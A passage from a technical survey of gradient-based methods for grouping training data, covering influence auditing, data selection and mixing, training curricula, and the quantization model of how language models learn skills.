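| Numbered list | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The result for bulleted lists is strong evidence that the atom controls something specific. The rate steadily rose with strength in one direction and fell in the other, and random damage to a model is very unlikely to make it write bulleted lists 94% of the time. The other increases are less convincing. A rate measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, and picking the highest of ten versions biases the result upward, so the gains of one and five points could easily be chance.

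The decreases are even weaker evidence, because almost any damage to the model could cause them. Rosser notes that strong steering with the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent. With the atom for missing input, the steered model replied "Okay." to incomplete requests, so the rate measured by pattern search was zero, even though the model was no more useful. Rosser concludes that all five behaviours could be suppressed to near zero, but code blocks fell only to 28%. Steering with random directions of the same length would be a better baseline than the unsteered model, because it would show how much an arbitrary change to the weights reduces each behaviour.

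Four of the five pattern searches detected only the form of an answer, and the fifth detected stock phrases that ask for clarification. None checked whether an answer was correct. The tests therefore show that some atoms control the form of the output, but they can't show that an atom contains an ability such as programming. Showing that would require testing atoms for arithmetic or grammar correction and measuring accuracy.

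Coherence did not predict how well an atom could steer the model. The bulleted-list atom had by far the largest positive effect but a coherence of only 0.103, while the yes-or-no atom had a coherence of 0.647 and added only 12 points. Rosser suggests that steering also depends on how often the model already shows a behaviour. Five atoms are too few to show a general relationship, but an auditor who read only the five most coherent atoms would have missed the most powerful one tested.

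Steering also doesn't prove that the atom's documents caused the behaviour. Rosser started from a version of Gemma that already followed instructions and could presumably write bulleted lists. The atom may be a control that existed before fine-tuning and these documents merely activate it. To test the causal claim, one could repeat the fine-tuning without the roughly 100 documents in which the atom is active and see whether the model writes fewer lists.

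### When to use a group and when to use a ranked list

A ranked list of documents is a poor guide to a behaviour that the model learned from many similar examples. The top ten may be near-copies of one another, and the list doesn't show whether there are ten more like them or a thousand. Grouping the examples shows how widespread the pattern is and gives the auditor a set large enough that removing it could change the behaviour.

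Totals over a group can also be more reliable than individual ranks. *Under the Influence* trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores pointed to those sentences. On average, the relevant sentences scored higher than the rest of the data in most settings. But for facts learned from Wikipedia, such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both the city and the country, and 66% mentioned just one of them. Some of those sentences may have helped indirectly, but an auditor who read only the top ten could easily blame the wrong source. The paper defined its groups in advance by what the sentences contained, so its results support scoring groups in general but not gradient clusters in particular.

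A ranked list is better when the cause is likely to be a few unusual documents, such as a poisoned or mislabelled example or a text the model has memorised. Keyword search may be even better if the auditor knows which words to look for. In the same study, keyword search found training sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself" perfectly, while at most 30% of the influence methods' top ten results were correct.

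A group's total influence misleads an auditor who assumes that all its members contributed equally. Suppose a group of 1,000 documents has a total influence of 50. Each document might have an influence of 0.05, or ten documents might have 5 each and the other 990 none. In the second case, removing the whole group would fix the problem but also discard 990 documents that didn't contribute to it. The spread of the individual scores distinguishes these cases. The members may also share only their answer format with the examples that caused the behaviour, in which case even a coherent group with a high total could be mostly irrelevant.

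Before acting on a group, an auditor can fine-tune the model again without it, and compare the result with a run that leaves out the same number of random documents with the same answer format. For an adapter trained on 5,000 documents, this takes only a few short training runs. If the behaviour weakens much more without the group than without the random documents, the auditor can split the group in two and repeat the test to see which half matters. If removing either half alone has little effect, the two halves probably teach the same thing, and the auditor would have to remove both.

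## Selecting and ordering training data with gradient groups

Auditors use gradient groups after training to explain what a model has learned. Developers can also use them before or during training to decide which examples to include, in what proportions and in what order. Selecting data by gradient group has outperformed random selection in several small experiments, but the evidence for ordering data by gradient is much weaker.

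### Picking a small subset from every cluster

LESS selects data for a target task. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *TAGCOS*, select data without a target. They look for a small subset whose average gradient is close to that of the whole dataset, so that training on the subset moves the model in about the same direction. Their method has four steps:

1. Warm up an adapter on a random 5% of the data and compute each example's Adam-adjusted gradient, projected to 8,192 dimensions.
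2. Sort the gradients into 100 clusters with k-means.
3. Divide the budget among the clusters in proportion to their size. A cluster with 2% of the data supplies 2% of the subset.
4. Within each cluster, pick examples whose weighted sum comes close to the centroid.

The last step uses a greedy algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the example whose gradient has the largest dot product with the centroid and gives it the best-fitting weight. Then it subtracts the weighted gradient from the centroid, picks the example whose gradient best matches the remainder, and refits all the weights after each pick.

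Suppose a cluster contains two copies of the gradient (1, 0) and one gradient (0.6, 0.8), which gives a centroid of (0.87, 0.27). The algorithm first picks one of the copies with a weight of 0.87, leaving a remainder of (0, 0.27). The other copy has a dot product of zero with this remainder, so the next pick is (0.6, 0.8). Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the two picks reproduce the centroid exactly. Taking the two examples closest to the centroid would have selected both copies.

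As written, the method keeps the selected examples but drops their weights. Training equally on the two examples would follow the direction (0.8, 0.4), about 9° from the centroid.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 17 instruction datasets with about 1.07 million examples in total, and trained Llama-2-7B on the selected 5%:

| Training data | TyDiQA | MMLU | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
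| Random 5% | 52.08 | 46.90 | 41.39 | 46.79 |
| 5% closest to gradient centroids | 38.83 | 48.73 | 41.48 | 43.01 |
| 5% by matching pursuit, no clusters | 53.64 | 46.10 | 40.47 | 46.74 |
| 5% by TAGCOS | 52.78 | 48.01 | 44.26 | 48.35 |
| All the data | 51.44 | 52.96 | 44.35 | 49.58 |

(The paper prints an average of 46.82 for matching pursuit without clusters, but its three scores average 46.74.)

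The selected 5% comes within 1.2 points of the full dataset, but a random 5% comes within 2.8 points, so much of this closeness isn't due to how the examples were chosen. On MMLU, the selected data is five points behind the full dataset. Zhang and colleagues write that TAGCOS does best on every task, but other selection methods scored higher on TyDiQA and MMLU, and most of its lead over random selection comes from BBH.

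The clusters seem to help, since matching pursuit without them did no better than random selection. But the average score varied erratically with the number of clusters. It was 47.25 with 10 clusters, 46.48 with 20, 48.35 with 100 and 47.44 with 200. If much of this variation is noise, a lead of 1.6 points over random selection is modest evidence that the method works. Mistral-7B provided further evidence, scoring 60.38 when trained on the data selected with Llama-2-7B's gradients, compared with 58.47 for random data.

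The theoretical argument for clustering is that matching pursuit has a stronger guarantee when it picks fewer examples at a time. Random groups would also reduce the number of picks, so running the same algorithm within them would show how much the gradient clusters contribute.

### Using clusters to compute fewer influence scores

LESS computes the gradient of every candidate at every checkpoint. In *ClusterUCB*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reduce this work by assuming that examples in the same gradient cluster have similar influence on the target. After scoring a few members of a cluster, the method can estimate whether the rest are worth scoring.

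They treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each cluster is a machine. A play means drawing a random example from the cluster and computing its influence score, which is the payout.

The method first sorts the pool into 150 clusters by gradient, then spends 5% of its scoring budget across all the clusters in proportion to their size. For every later draw, it chooses the cluster with the highest value of:

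U = average score so far + β × standard deviation of the scores so far

Wang and colleagues set β to 1. When the budget runs out, the method ranks all the examples it has scored and keeps the best.

The standard deviation matters because the aim is to find the highest-scoring examples, which may not be in the cluster with the highest average. Suppose one cluster has an average score of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Their U values are 0.06 and 0.07, so the next draw comes from the second cluster. If the scores are normally distributed, about 11% of the second cluster's examples score above 0.08, compared with 0.1% of the first cluster's.

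Wang and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of 407,740 examples for each of four benchmarks. They combined ClusterUCB with LESS and with Dynamic, a method that selects new data at the start of every epoch. These are the average scores for Llama-2-7B:

| Which examples the method scores | LESS | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| A random 20% | 34.6 | 36.6 |
| 20% chosen by ClusterUCB | 36.8 | 37.6 |

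Random selection without scoring averaged 32.5. With a budget of 20%, ClusterUCB found between 69% and 94% of the examples that full scoring would have selected, depending on the benchmark, while choosing clusters at random found 19% to 26%. This is strong evidence that high-scoring examples are concentrated in a few gradient clusters. But the test was favourable, because the scores came from the same early checkpoint as the clusters.

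Scoring 20% of the pool with ClusterUCB saves 55% of LESS's gradient computation rather than 80%, because the clustering itself requires a gradient for every example. LESS alone makes four full gradient passes over the pool, one per checkpoint. With ClusterUCB, LESS makes one full pass for the clustering and a fifth of a pass at each of the four checkpoints, or 1.8 in total. The saving can disappear when there are several targets. LESS alone can reuse its stored gradients for any target, but ClusterUCB draws different examples for each one, so four targets could take up to 4.2 passes, compared with four for LESS alone. Clustering text embeddings instead would avoid the initial gradient pass, but it would work only if those clusters also concentrated the high scores.

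### Random selection at larger scale

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested popular ways of selecting instruction data across different datasets, budgets and benchmarks. The methods often failed to beat random selection consistently, and selecting the data could take more resources than fine-tuning on all of it. This is a particular problem for gradient methods. A gradient pass takes about as much computation as an epoch of training, so four passes take about as much as training on the entire pool for four epochs. The selection saves computation overall only if several training runs, or a larger model, use the selected data.

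Most tests of selection methods use pools of a few hundred thousand examples. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used pools of up to 5.8 million and averaged Llama-2-7B's scores over seven benchmarks. They selected a separate dataset for each benchmark in the first two columns below, and one dataset for all seven in the last.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
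|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

RDS+ compares candidates with target examples using the model's internal representations, averaged over tokens, and needs no gradients. In the last column, the other methods tested scored below balanced random selection, except for one based on text embeddings, which scored 48.0.

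LESS, the only gradient method in the comparison, beat balanced random selection on six of the seven benchmarks in the small pool but lost by eight points on code. A method that needs much less compute beat LESS by 2.2 points in the small pool and improved further in the large one. Ivison and colleagues didn't have the compute to run LESS's three gradient passes over the large pool, so their results don't show that gradient selection fails at scale.

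Balanced sampling, which took equal numbers of examples from each source as far as the supply allowed, raised the average by 3.0 points in the last column and required only the names of the datasets. Zhang and colleagues compared TAGCOS with uniform random selection, so its lead might be smaller over a balanced sample.

### Deciding what data to generate

When a language model writes the training data, a developer can use gradients to decide which new examples are worth keeping. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, first needed a measure of how varied a dataset's gradients are. They compute the gradients with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, scale them to length 1 and project them to 1,024 dimensions. They then build the table of dot products between all pairs, divide it by the number of examples, and combine its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which add up to 1:

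G-Vendi = exp(−(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + …))

The result is roughly the number of directions in which the gradients are spread. It is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 2 if they split evenly between two perpendicular directions. If 90% point one way and 10% point the other, it is only 1.38. Two exactly opposite gradients also give a score of 1, because the measure ignores sign. A dataset of near-copies can therefore get the same score as one whose examples directly conflict.

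Jung and colleagues tested the measure by training models on about 300 subsets of synthetic data, controlling for size and quality, and evaluating them on benchmarks unlike the training data. The rank correlation between G-Vendi and performance was about 0.9 for both maths and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The same kind of score computed from text embeddings had a correlation of 0.75 for maths and 0.84 for inference. Some diverse sets of 10,000 examples led to better performance than less diverse sets of 100,000.

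Prismatic Synthesis, the generation method, aims to increase this diversity by repeating three steps:

1. Cluster the existing examples by gradient with k-means, using one cluster for every 100 examples.
2. Show a language model five existing examples and ask it to write a new one.
3. Keep the new example only if its gradient falls in the smaller half of the clusters.

When the dataset has 100,000 examples, they are grouped into 1,000 clusters, and a new example is added only if it falls in one of the 500 smallest. Repeating this process could easily add mistakes to the dataset, because an example with a wrong answer may have an unusual gradient. Jung and colleagues therefore had a 32-billion-parameter model solve each maths problem three times and kept only the problems on which at least two answers agreed.

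The final maths dataset has about a million problems. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 75.25 on seven benchmarks, compared with 72.80 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, whose training solutions came from a model with 671 billion parameters. That comparison depends on much more than clustering. A better test compared ways of generating up to 100,000 examples. Ordinary generation and prompting with varied fictional personas both stopped improving the model at 50,000 to 100,000 examples, while the gradient-based method kept improving it. Also testing a version that keeps examples from sparse clusters of text embeddings would show whether the gradients are necessary.

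### Setting the proportions of groups during training

Unlike selection, which picks the examples a model trains on, data mixing sets how often the model trains on each group. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced a mixing method called R&B (Regroup and Balance). It forms groups by running k-means on text embeddings, although its theory defines good groups by gradient alignment. It uses gradients only to set the groups' proportions.

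During training, R&B collects the final layer's gradients for each group. These gradients are a by-product of ordinary training steps, so the extra computation on one dataset, Super-NaturalInstructions, was only 0.009%. At the end of each round, the method calculates aᵢ, the average dot product between group i's gradient and those of all the groups, weighted by how common each group is in the evaluation data. It then sets:

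proportion of group i = exp(λ aᵢ / length of a) / sum of the same expression over all groups

The constant λ controls how strongly the proportions respond to the gradients.

Suppose a model with two parameters starts at (0, 0) and trains on three equally common groups of examples. Group P has its lowest loss at (2, 0), Q at (2, 1) and R at (−1, 1). Each group's loss is half the squared distance to its best point, so training on a group moves the model straight towards that point. At the start, the gradients of P and Q reinforce each other, with a cosine of 0.89. R's gradient conflicts with both, with a cosine of −0.71 with P's and −0.32 with Q's.

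The average dot products are 2 for P, 2.67 for Q and −0.33 for R. With λ = 1, the next round contains 37% P, 45% Q and 18% R. If training then moves the model to (1.5, 0.5), the losses on P and Q become small and the loss on R rises from 1 to 3.25. The same formula now assigns 61% of the following round to R. The method therefore favours the groups that help each other at first, then shifts towards the one it had sampled least.

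An ablation with a 125-million-parameter model separates the effects of the two steps. These are final losses, where lower is better:

| Groups and proportions | Super-NaturalInstructions | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Original groups, fixed proportions | 2.591 | 2.788 |
| Original groups, gradient-based proportions | 2.520 | 2.783 |
| Embedding clusters, fixed proportions | 2.454 | 2.761 |
| Embedding clusters, gradient-based proportions | 2.381 | 2.765 |

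On Super-NaturalInstructions, regrouping the data and adjusting the groups' proportions with gradients both helped, with regrouping contributing about twice as much. On Dolly, adjusting the proportions after regrouping slightly increased the loss. On a set of mathematical reasoning solutions, regrouping lowered the loss from 0.7517 to 0.7449, and gradient-based proportions added nothing. The results favour regrouping data by its text; using gradients can also help, but less reliably.

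### Ordering examples by average gradient similarity

A curriculum presents training data in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) replaced human ideas of difficulty with a score based on gradients. They trained a model on randomly ordered data for ten epochs and saved a checkpoint after each. At every checkpoint, they scored each document by the average cosine similarity between its gradient and those of all the other documents. Typical documents therefore score higher than unusual ones.

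They built ten schedules from these scores:

- Six go through all the data in every epoch, in ascending or descending order of score. There are three versions of each: plain, shuffled within blocks of 1,000 documents, and shuffled with scores that also count earlier epochs.
- Two divide the documents into ten segments by total score and move through the segments from low to high or from high to low, without returning to earlier ones.
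- One alternates between high-scoring and low-scoring segments.
- One discards the lower-scoring half of the documents in each epoch and shuffles the rest.

Schoenegger and colleagues trained small RoBERTa and Llama models, with 126 million and 97 million parameters, on three datasets of about 10 million words each. The table shows average benchmark accuracy for the schedule that produced the best overall model, which uses ascending order and counts earlier epochs:

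| Dataset | RoBERTa, random order | RoBERTa, curriculum | Llama, random order | Llama, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 46.6% | 55.3% | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| Equal words per difficulty level | 51.2% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Equal words per level and document | 49.2% | 53.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |

RoBERTa, which had done worse than Llama with the data in random order, gained a lot, while Llama gained little. Neither starting with typical examples nor starting with unusual ones was consistently better. The schedules that moved through the segments without returning to earlier ones lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 5 points. On the original mixture, a handmade order that began with speech to children raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 11.8 points, nearly as much as the best gradient-based schedule (12.4 points). Each result comes from a single run, since there were 84 models for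 84 combinations of model, dataset and schedule.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come from putting examples with similar scores in the same batch. Shuffling the order of the batches while keeping their contents fixed would test this. But similar scores don't imply similar gradients. If the average gradient points along (1, 0), the gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have the same score, although their cosine similarity is −0.28.

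The score also uses only gradients from the input embeddings, which Kim and colleagues left out, so documents could score highly just because they share many words. In the schedule that discarded half the documents, speech to children rose from about half of the documents to over 90%.

### Examples that reinforcement learning fails to teach

A curriculum should be most useful if early examples prepare the model for later ones. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) studies a case where this doesn't happen. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, and a program rewards the correct answers. In the paper, a maths problem is hard if the model initially solves it in less than 10% of attempts. A hard problem is unlearnable if the model finds at least one correct answer during training but its success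 rate is still below 10% afterwards.

With Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable and 26% were learnable. The model never produced a correct answer to most of the others. The researchers computed gradients from the model's correct answers before training. The gradients of unlearnable problems had low cosine similarity with one another, and much lower similarity with the rest of the data than those of learnable or easy problems did. The unlearnable problems are scattered outliers, so a clustering algorithm would probably not put them in a group of their own.

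The researchers tried to fix this with a staged curriculum. In the first stage, they trained only on the other problems until the model stopped improving. In the second, they added the unlearnable problems, mixed with an equal number from the first stage. The success rate on the unlearnable problems was no better than with ordinary training, and accuracy on the validation problems fell when the second stage began. Generating similar problems didn't help much either. The new problems were often learnable, but their gradients had little in common with those of the originals.

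Low gradient similarity may be a symptom of the difficulty rather than its cause. A language model graded the reasoning in correct answers and found it much poorer for unlearnable problems, with some answers reaching the right number despite serious mistakes. Rewarding such an answer reinforces reasoning that won't work on other problems, which could explain why its gradient is unlike other gradients. More training before reinforcement learning may help. Two versions of Llama-3.2-3B trained on an extra 20 billion tokens had higher gradient similarity on hard problems, but the experiment didn't test whether those problems became learnable.

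This result seems to conflict with Prismatic Synthesis, which collects examples with unusual gradients. The quality of the answers may explain the difference. Jung and colleagues used solutions from a much stronger model and kept only those with some agreement, while Chen and colleagues used the weak model's own successes. A developer who looks for unusual gradients should therefore check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

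### What a curriculum of gradient clusters would have to decide

None of the works discussed here trains on whole gradient clusters one after another. R&B changes the proportions of groups over time, but its groups come from text embeddings. The Dynamic version of ClusterUCB draws new examples from gradient clusters in each epoch, but it chooses those examples for their influence on a target and doesn't schedule the clusters.

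The groups P, Q and R show what such a curriculum would have to decide. If gradients never changed, the order would make no difference, because the same steps add up to the same total in any order. Order matters only because each step changes the gradients that follow. Suppose training has three phases, and each moves the model halfway towards the best point of the group it uses, or towards the average of those points if it uses several groups. The final losses are:

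| Schedule | P | Q | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| All three groups mixed throughout | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.84 | 3.37 |
| P, then Q, then R | 1.81 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 4.19 |
| R, then P, then Q | 0.39 | 0.27 | 2.89 | 3.55 |
| P, then R, then Q | 0.78 | 0.53 | 2.03 | 3.34 |
| P, then P and Q, then all three | 0.39 | 0.43 | 2.68 | 3.49 |

Which group the model trains on last has a large effect on the result. Ending with the conflicting group R undoes most of the progress on P and Q, while starting with R leaves R's loss almost three times as high as before training. The best order beats ordinary mixing by only 0.03, and two of the three strict orders do worse than mixing. A developer would need a rule for choosing the order, such as average alignment with the other clusters, and a reason to expect that order to beat mixing.

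*Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 curriculum strategies and distinguishes them partly by what happens to earlier data. Some schedules use each example in only one stage, some keep every example once it has entered, and some train on everything throughout but change the proportions. In the example, keeping earlier groups reduces the total loss from 4.19 to 3.49 when R comes last. Schoenegger and colleagues' schedules that never returned to earlier segments performed poorly, which also favours keeping earlier data.

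**Re-clustering.** After one phase on P and one on Q, the model is at (1.5, 0.5), and the cosine between the two groups' gradients has fallen from 0.89 to 0, so the gradients are now perpendicular. In real training, Wang and colleagues found that clusters computed at the start became less useful for finding high-influence examples on most benchmarks. They kept the original clusters because updating them takes more computation and the selected examples still had high influence. A curriculum could reduce that computation by re-clustering only a sample. It would also need a record of which examples the model has already trained on, because the new clusters may not match the old ones.

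An experiment could test these choices by fine-tuning the same model on the same examples, for the same number of steps, under these conditions:

1. All the data in random order.
2. Gradient clusters one at a time, in the order given by the chosen rule.
3. The same clusters in reverse order and in several random orders.
4. Random groups of the same sizes, one at a time.
5. Clusters of text embeddings and groups based on answer format, each one at a time.
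6. Batches that each come from a single gradient cluster, with the batches in random order.

Researchers could then test the most promising order with and without overlap, and with and without re-clustering. The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up, since a declining rate would give later clusters smaller steps. The comparison needs several random seeds because the differences may be small. After each phase, they would measure the loss on unseen examples from every cluster to see when training on one cluster undoes progress on another.

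If the chosen order beats both its reverse and the random orders, the sequence matters. If the shuffled single-cluster batches do as well, the benefit comes from what each batch contains. Grouping by answer format is an important control because gradient clusters may largely follow format. A model that trains on yes-or-no questions last might answer other questions with "yes" or "no", and its benchmark scores would then depend on which format came last.

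## Whether the groups correspond to skills

Researchers often describe gradient clusters as skills. Sridharan and colleagues, for example, describe GradientSpace's groups as latent skills in unlabelled data. "Skill" has at least three meanings here, and evidence that a group is a skill in one sense may be only weak evidence that it is a skill in the others.

### Three meanings of "skill"

| Claim about a cluster | Evidence it needs |
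|---|---|
| The model handles all the members with the same internal mechanism | Disabling the same parts of the network hurts the members much more than other examples |
| Training on some members improves the others | Better results on members left out of training than after training on as much other data in the same format |
| The cluster matches an ability people would name | People who have read some of the members can pick out the rest from a mixed set |

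Groups based on gradient direction can differ from the skills people would name. A model might recall the answers to small multiplications and calculate the large ones, so a single named skill would involve two mechanisms. Training on yes-or-no questions about one subject can also improve a model's answers to yes-or-no questions about an unrelated subject, because both teach the same answer format, although few people would call using that format a skill.

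Gradient alignment is closest to the claim about training, because it predicts the effect of a small step. That claim still needs evidence that the benefit lasts through a whole training run and extends to new examples. The claim about mechanisms requires the further assumption that examples the model handles in the same way have similar gradients.

The assumption that the groups correspond to skills is more plausible for examples the model already gets right, because their gradients pass through whatever mechanism produces the correct answer. If the model gets an example wrong, it may not have a working mechanism yet, and the gradient shows only which changes would help. Fine-tuning data usually contains many examples the model gets wrong.

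### The quantization model

The idea that gradients reveal skills draws heavily on the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. They proposed it to explain how a language model's average loss can fall smoothly as the model grows, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly.

The model makes three assumptions:

1. Knowledge and skills come in discrete units, called quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not.
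2. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and networks learn them in order of usefulness.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law. The k-th most common quantum has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

Suppose each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. Once a network has learned the n most common quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

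remaining loss ∝ p₍ₙ₊₁₎ + p₍ₙ₊₂₎ + … ∝ 1/n^α

Each new quantum suddenly lowers the loss on a few tokens, but the average loss over all tokens falls smoothly. If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to network size, so the loss falls as a power of network size, with the same exponent α.

For Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083, leaving out the largest model, which didn't fit the trend. At this exponent, doubling the number of parameters removes only about 6% of the remaining loss. From this α, the theory predicts that the frequencies of the quanta fall with an exponent of −1.083, which clustering can test.

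The theory worked well on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned most subtasks abruptly and at different times, while the average loss fell smoothly. Discrete learning can therefore produce a smooth loss curve, but the researchers built this dataset out of discrete tasks, and ordinary text may not have that structure.

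### Quanta discovery from gradients

Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in a real language model by clustering the gradients of 10,000 tokens from the test portion of the Pile, a large collection of text. They used the smallest Pythia model and only tokens it predicted confidently, since a model can't have a mechanism for predictions it fails to make. They left the embedding and unembedding tables out of the gradients, as Kim and colleagues later did.

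Many of the 400 clusters, but not all, showed a recognisable pattern. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for what looked like one reason. In a more abstract cluster, the model continued a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens were various numbers.

Another clustering used tokens from a model trained on simple children's stories. One group contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained commas after phrases such as "A few moments later". A third contained nouns that the story had already mentioned, such as "sunflower" and "letter". This last group looks most like a general ability, because the correct word differs from one example to the next, whereas "Once upon a time" is a memorised phrase.

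Michaud and colleagues excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying, where the same three-token sequence had already appeared in the text. They did so partly because such tokens are very common, and partly because the method had trouble putting them in the same cluster in early experiments. That trouble counts against the claim about mechanisms, because this kind of copying is one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models. Interpretability researchers call it induction and have traced it to particular attention heads.

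Copied tokens share a mechanism but can be any word. If grouping by gradient direction doesn't put them together, gradient similarity may depend more on which token the model predicts than on how it predicts it. The researchers mention the problem only in passing and give no figures, so it is a reason to doubt that the groups correspond to skills, but not proof against it.

They then compared the cluster sizes with the theory. They sorted the clusters from largest to smallest, plotted size against rank for many values of K, and measured the slope along the outer edge of all the curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000 the slope was −1.24, against a predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two are compatible.

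This agreement is weak evidence, because the same method missed the true slope by 0.3 on the artificial subtasks. The cluster sizes may also partly reflect how common the tokens are, since most clusters contain a single predicted token and word frequencies follow a power law with a slope of about −1 (Zipf's law).

Michaud and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that clustering assumes each token depends on a single quantum, which they doubt. The loss on some tokens does drop suddenly at one model size, as it should if those tokens depend on a single quantum, but these drops could be noise, since there was only one training run per size. The researchers think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and they accept that learning may be gradual.

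### Later work on the quantization model

Some later work tests the theory's predictions about loss without looking at clusters. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, repeating the text many times. They fitted several formulas to the three smaller amounts and used them to predict the loss for the largest:

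| Formula | Fitted constants | Typical error in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, the standard formula | 5 | 0.031 |
| Derived from the quantization model | 4 | 0.015 |
| The same, with an adjustable transition (SoftQ) | 5 | 0.006 |

The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for model size and data. In the quantization model, both limit the number of skills a network can learn, so extra data helps a large model more than a small one, as it did in the experiments. That result supports the view that size and data limit learning jointly, but it doesn't show that the learned units are discrete or that gradient clusters can find them.

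The theory is less accurate about training time. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss should fall as a power of the number of training steps, with exponent α/(α + 1). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this usually underestimates the true exponent. On the artificial subtasks, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was 0.45. For Pythia, the prediction was too high, at about 0.077 compared with measured values between 0.037 and 0.06. Evidently, frequency alone doesn't determine how fast a network learns something.

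Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add a second factor, the difficulty of a skill given what the network can already do:

priority = share of examples that need the skill / difficulty given current skills

A skill that 10% of examples need, with a difficulty of 5, has a priority of 0.02. A skill that only 4% need, with a difficulty of 1, has a priority of 0.04, so the network should learn it first. Learning it may then make the other skill easier.

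They also consider examples that need several skills. In one of their artificial tasks, the answer is 0 if two hidden bits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that can compute neither bit can only learn that the answer is 1 three quarters of the time, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. If it can compute one bit, it can predict the answer with certainty when that bit is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so the loss is 0.5 bits. If it can compute both, the loss is zero. The loss on a typical task paused near 0.5 bits before falling again, so a single example can show two separate improvements.

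To find such overlapping groups in a trained network, Minniti and colleagues measure how much each example gains between checkpoints, using the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient of the training data. They then approximate these gains as a sum:

gain of example e at time t ≈ a₁(e) × ρ₁(t) + a₂(e) × ρ₂(t) + …

Each a is 1 if the example belongs to that group and 0 if it doesn't, and ρ is the group's gain over time. If one group gains 4, 1 and 0 over three periods and another gains 0, 1 and 3, an example in both groups gains the sum, which is 4, 2 and 3.

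This method found 13 candidate groups in a small Transformer that learned to write numbers as English words ("346" becomes "three hundred forty six"). A simpler model built from these groups, with 36% of the parameters, predicted the same next word as the original in 84.7% of cases. Of its 39 small components, 23 matched a simple description, such as a particular output word or position, with an F1 score above 0.7 on examples not used to choose the description.

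Disabling the connections between these parts made the simpler model much worse, but it's not yet known whether the original Transformer works the same way. Minniti and colleagues say that applying the method to less structured tasks will require checking both this and whether the groups stay the same across training runs. They haven't tested the method on natural language. Examples with conflicting gradients can gain equally from the average gradient, so examples grouped by their gains may not have coherent gradients.

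*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) offers a different explanation for the pattern that the theory describes, deriving quanta from clusters in the data itself. In its model, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and each cluster contributes to the loss roughly in proportion to its size. Finding groups whose sizes follow a power law therefore wouldn't prove that the network contains a separate module for each group.

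*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that a model trained on algorithmic tasks gradually built up internal features while its performance was still poor, then abruptly mastered the whole task. A sharp drop in loss may therefore mark only the point at which the model completes a mechanism it had been developing for some time.

### Hidden breakthroughs and the skill of carrying

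If an example depends on several skills, its loss curve mixes their effects. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate the effects by splitting each change in loss among directions in parameter space. Their method, POLCA, has three steps:

1. At regular points in training, find a direction in which the loss curves steeply, perpendicular to the directions already chosen. Drop any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run.
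2. For each token, estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along each direction b:

   change along b ≈ (b · gradient) × (b · movement of the parameters)

A small correction accounts for curvature. The method then adds up these changes over time to get one curve per token and direction, and clusters the curves separately for each direction.

Suppose a token's gradient is (3, −2) and the parameters move by (−0.1, −0.1). Movement along the first direction lowers the loss by 0.3 and movement along the second raises it by 0.2, but the ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.1. Because the method clusters each direction separately, the token can belong to different groups for the two directions.

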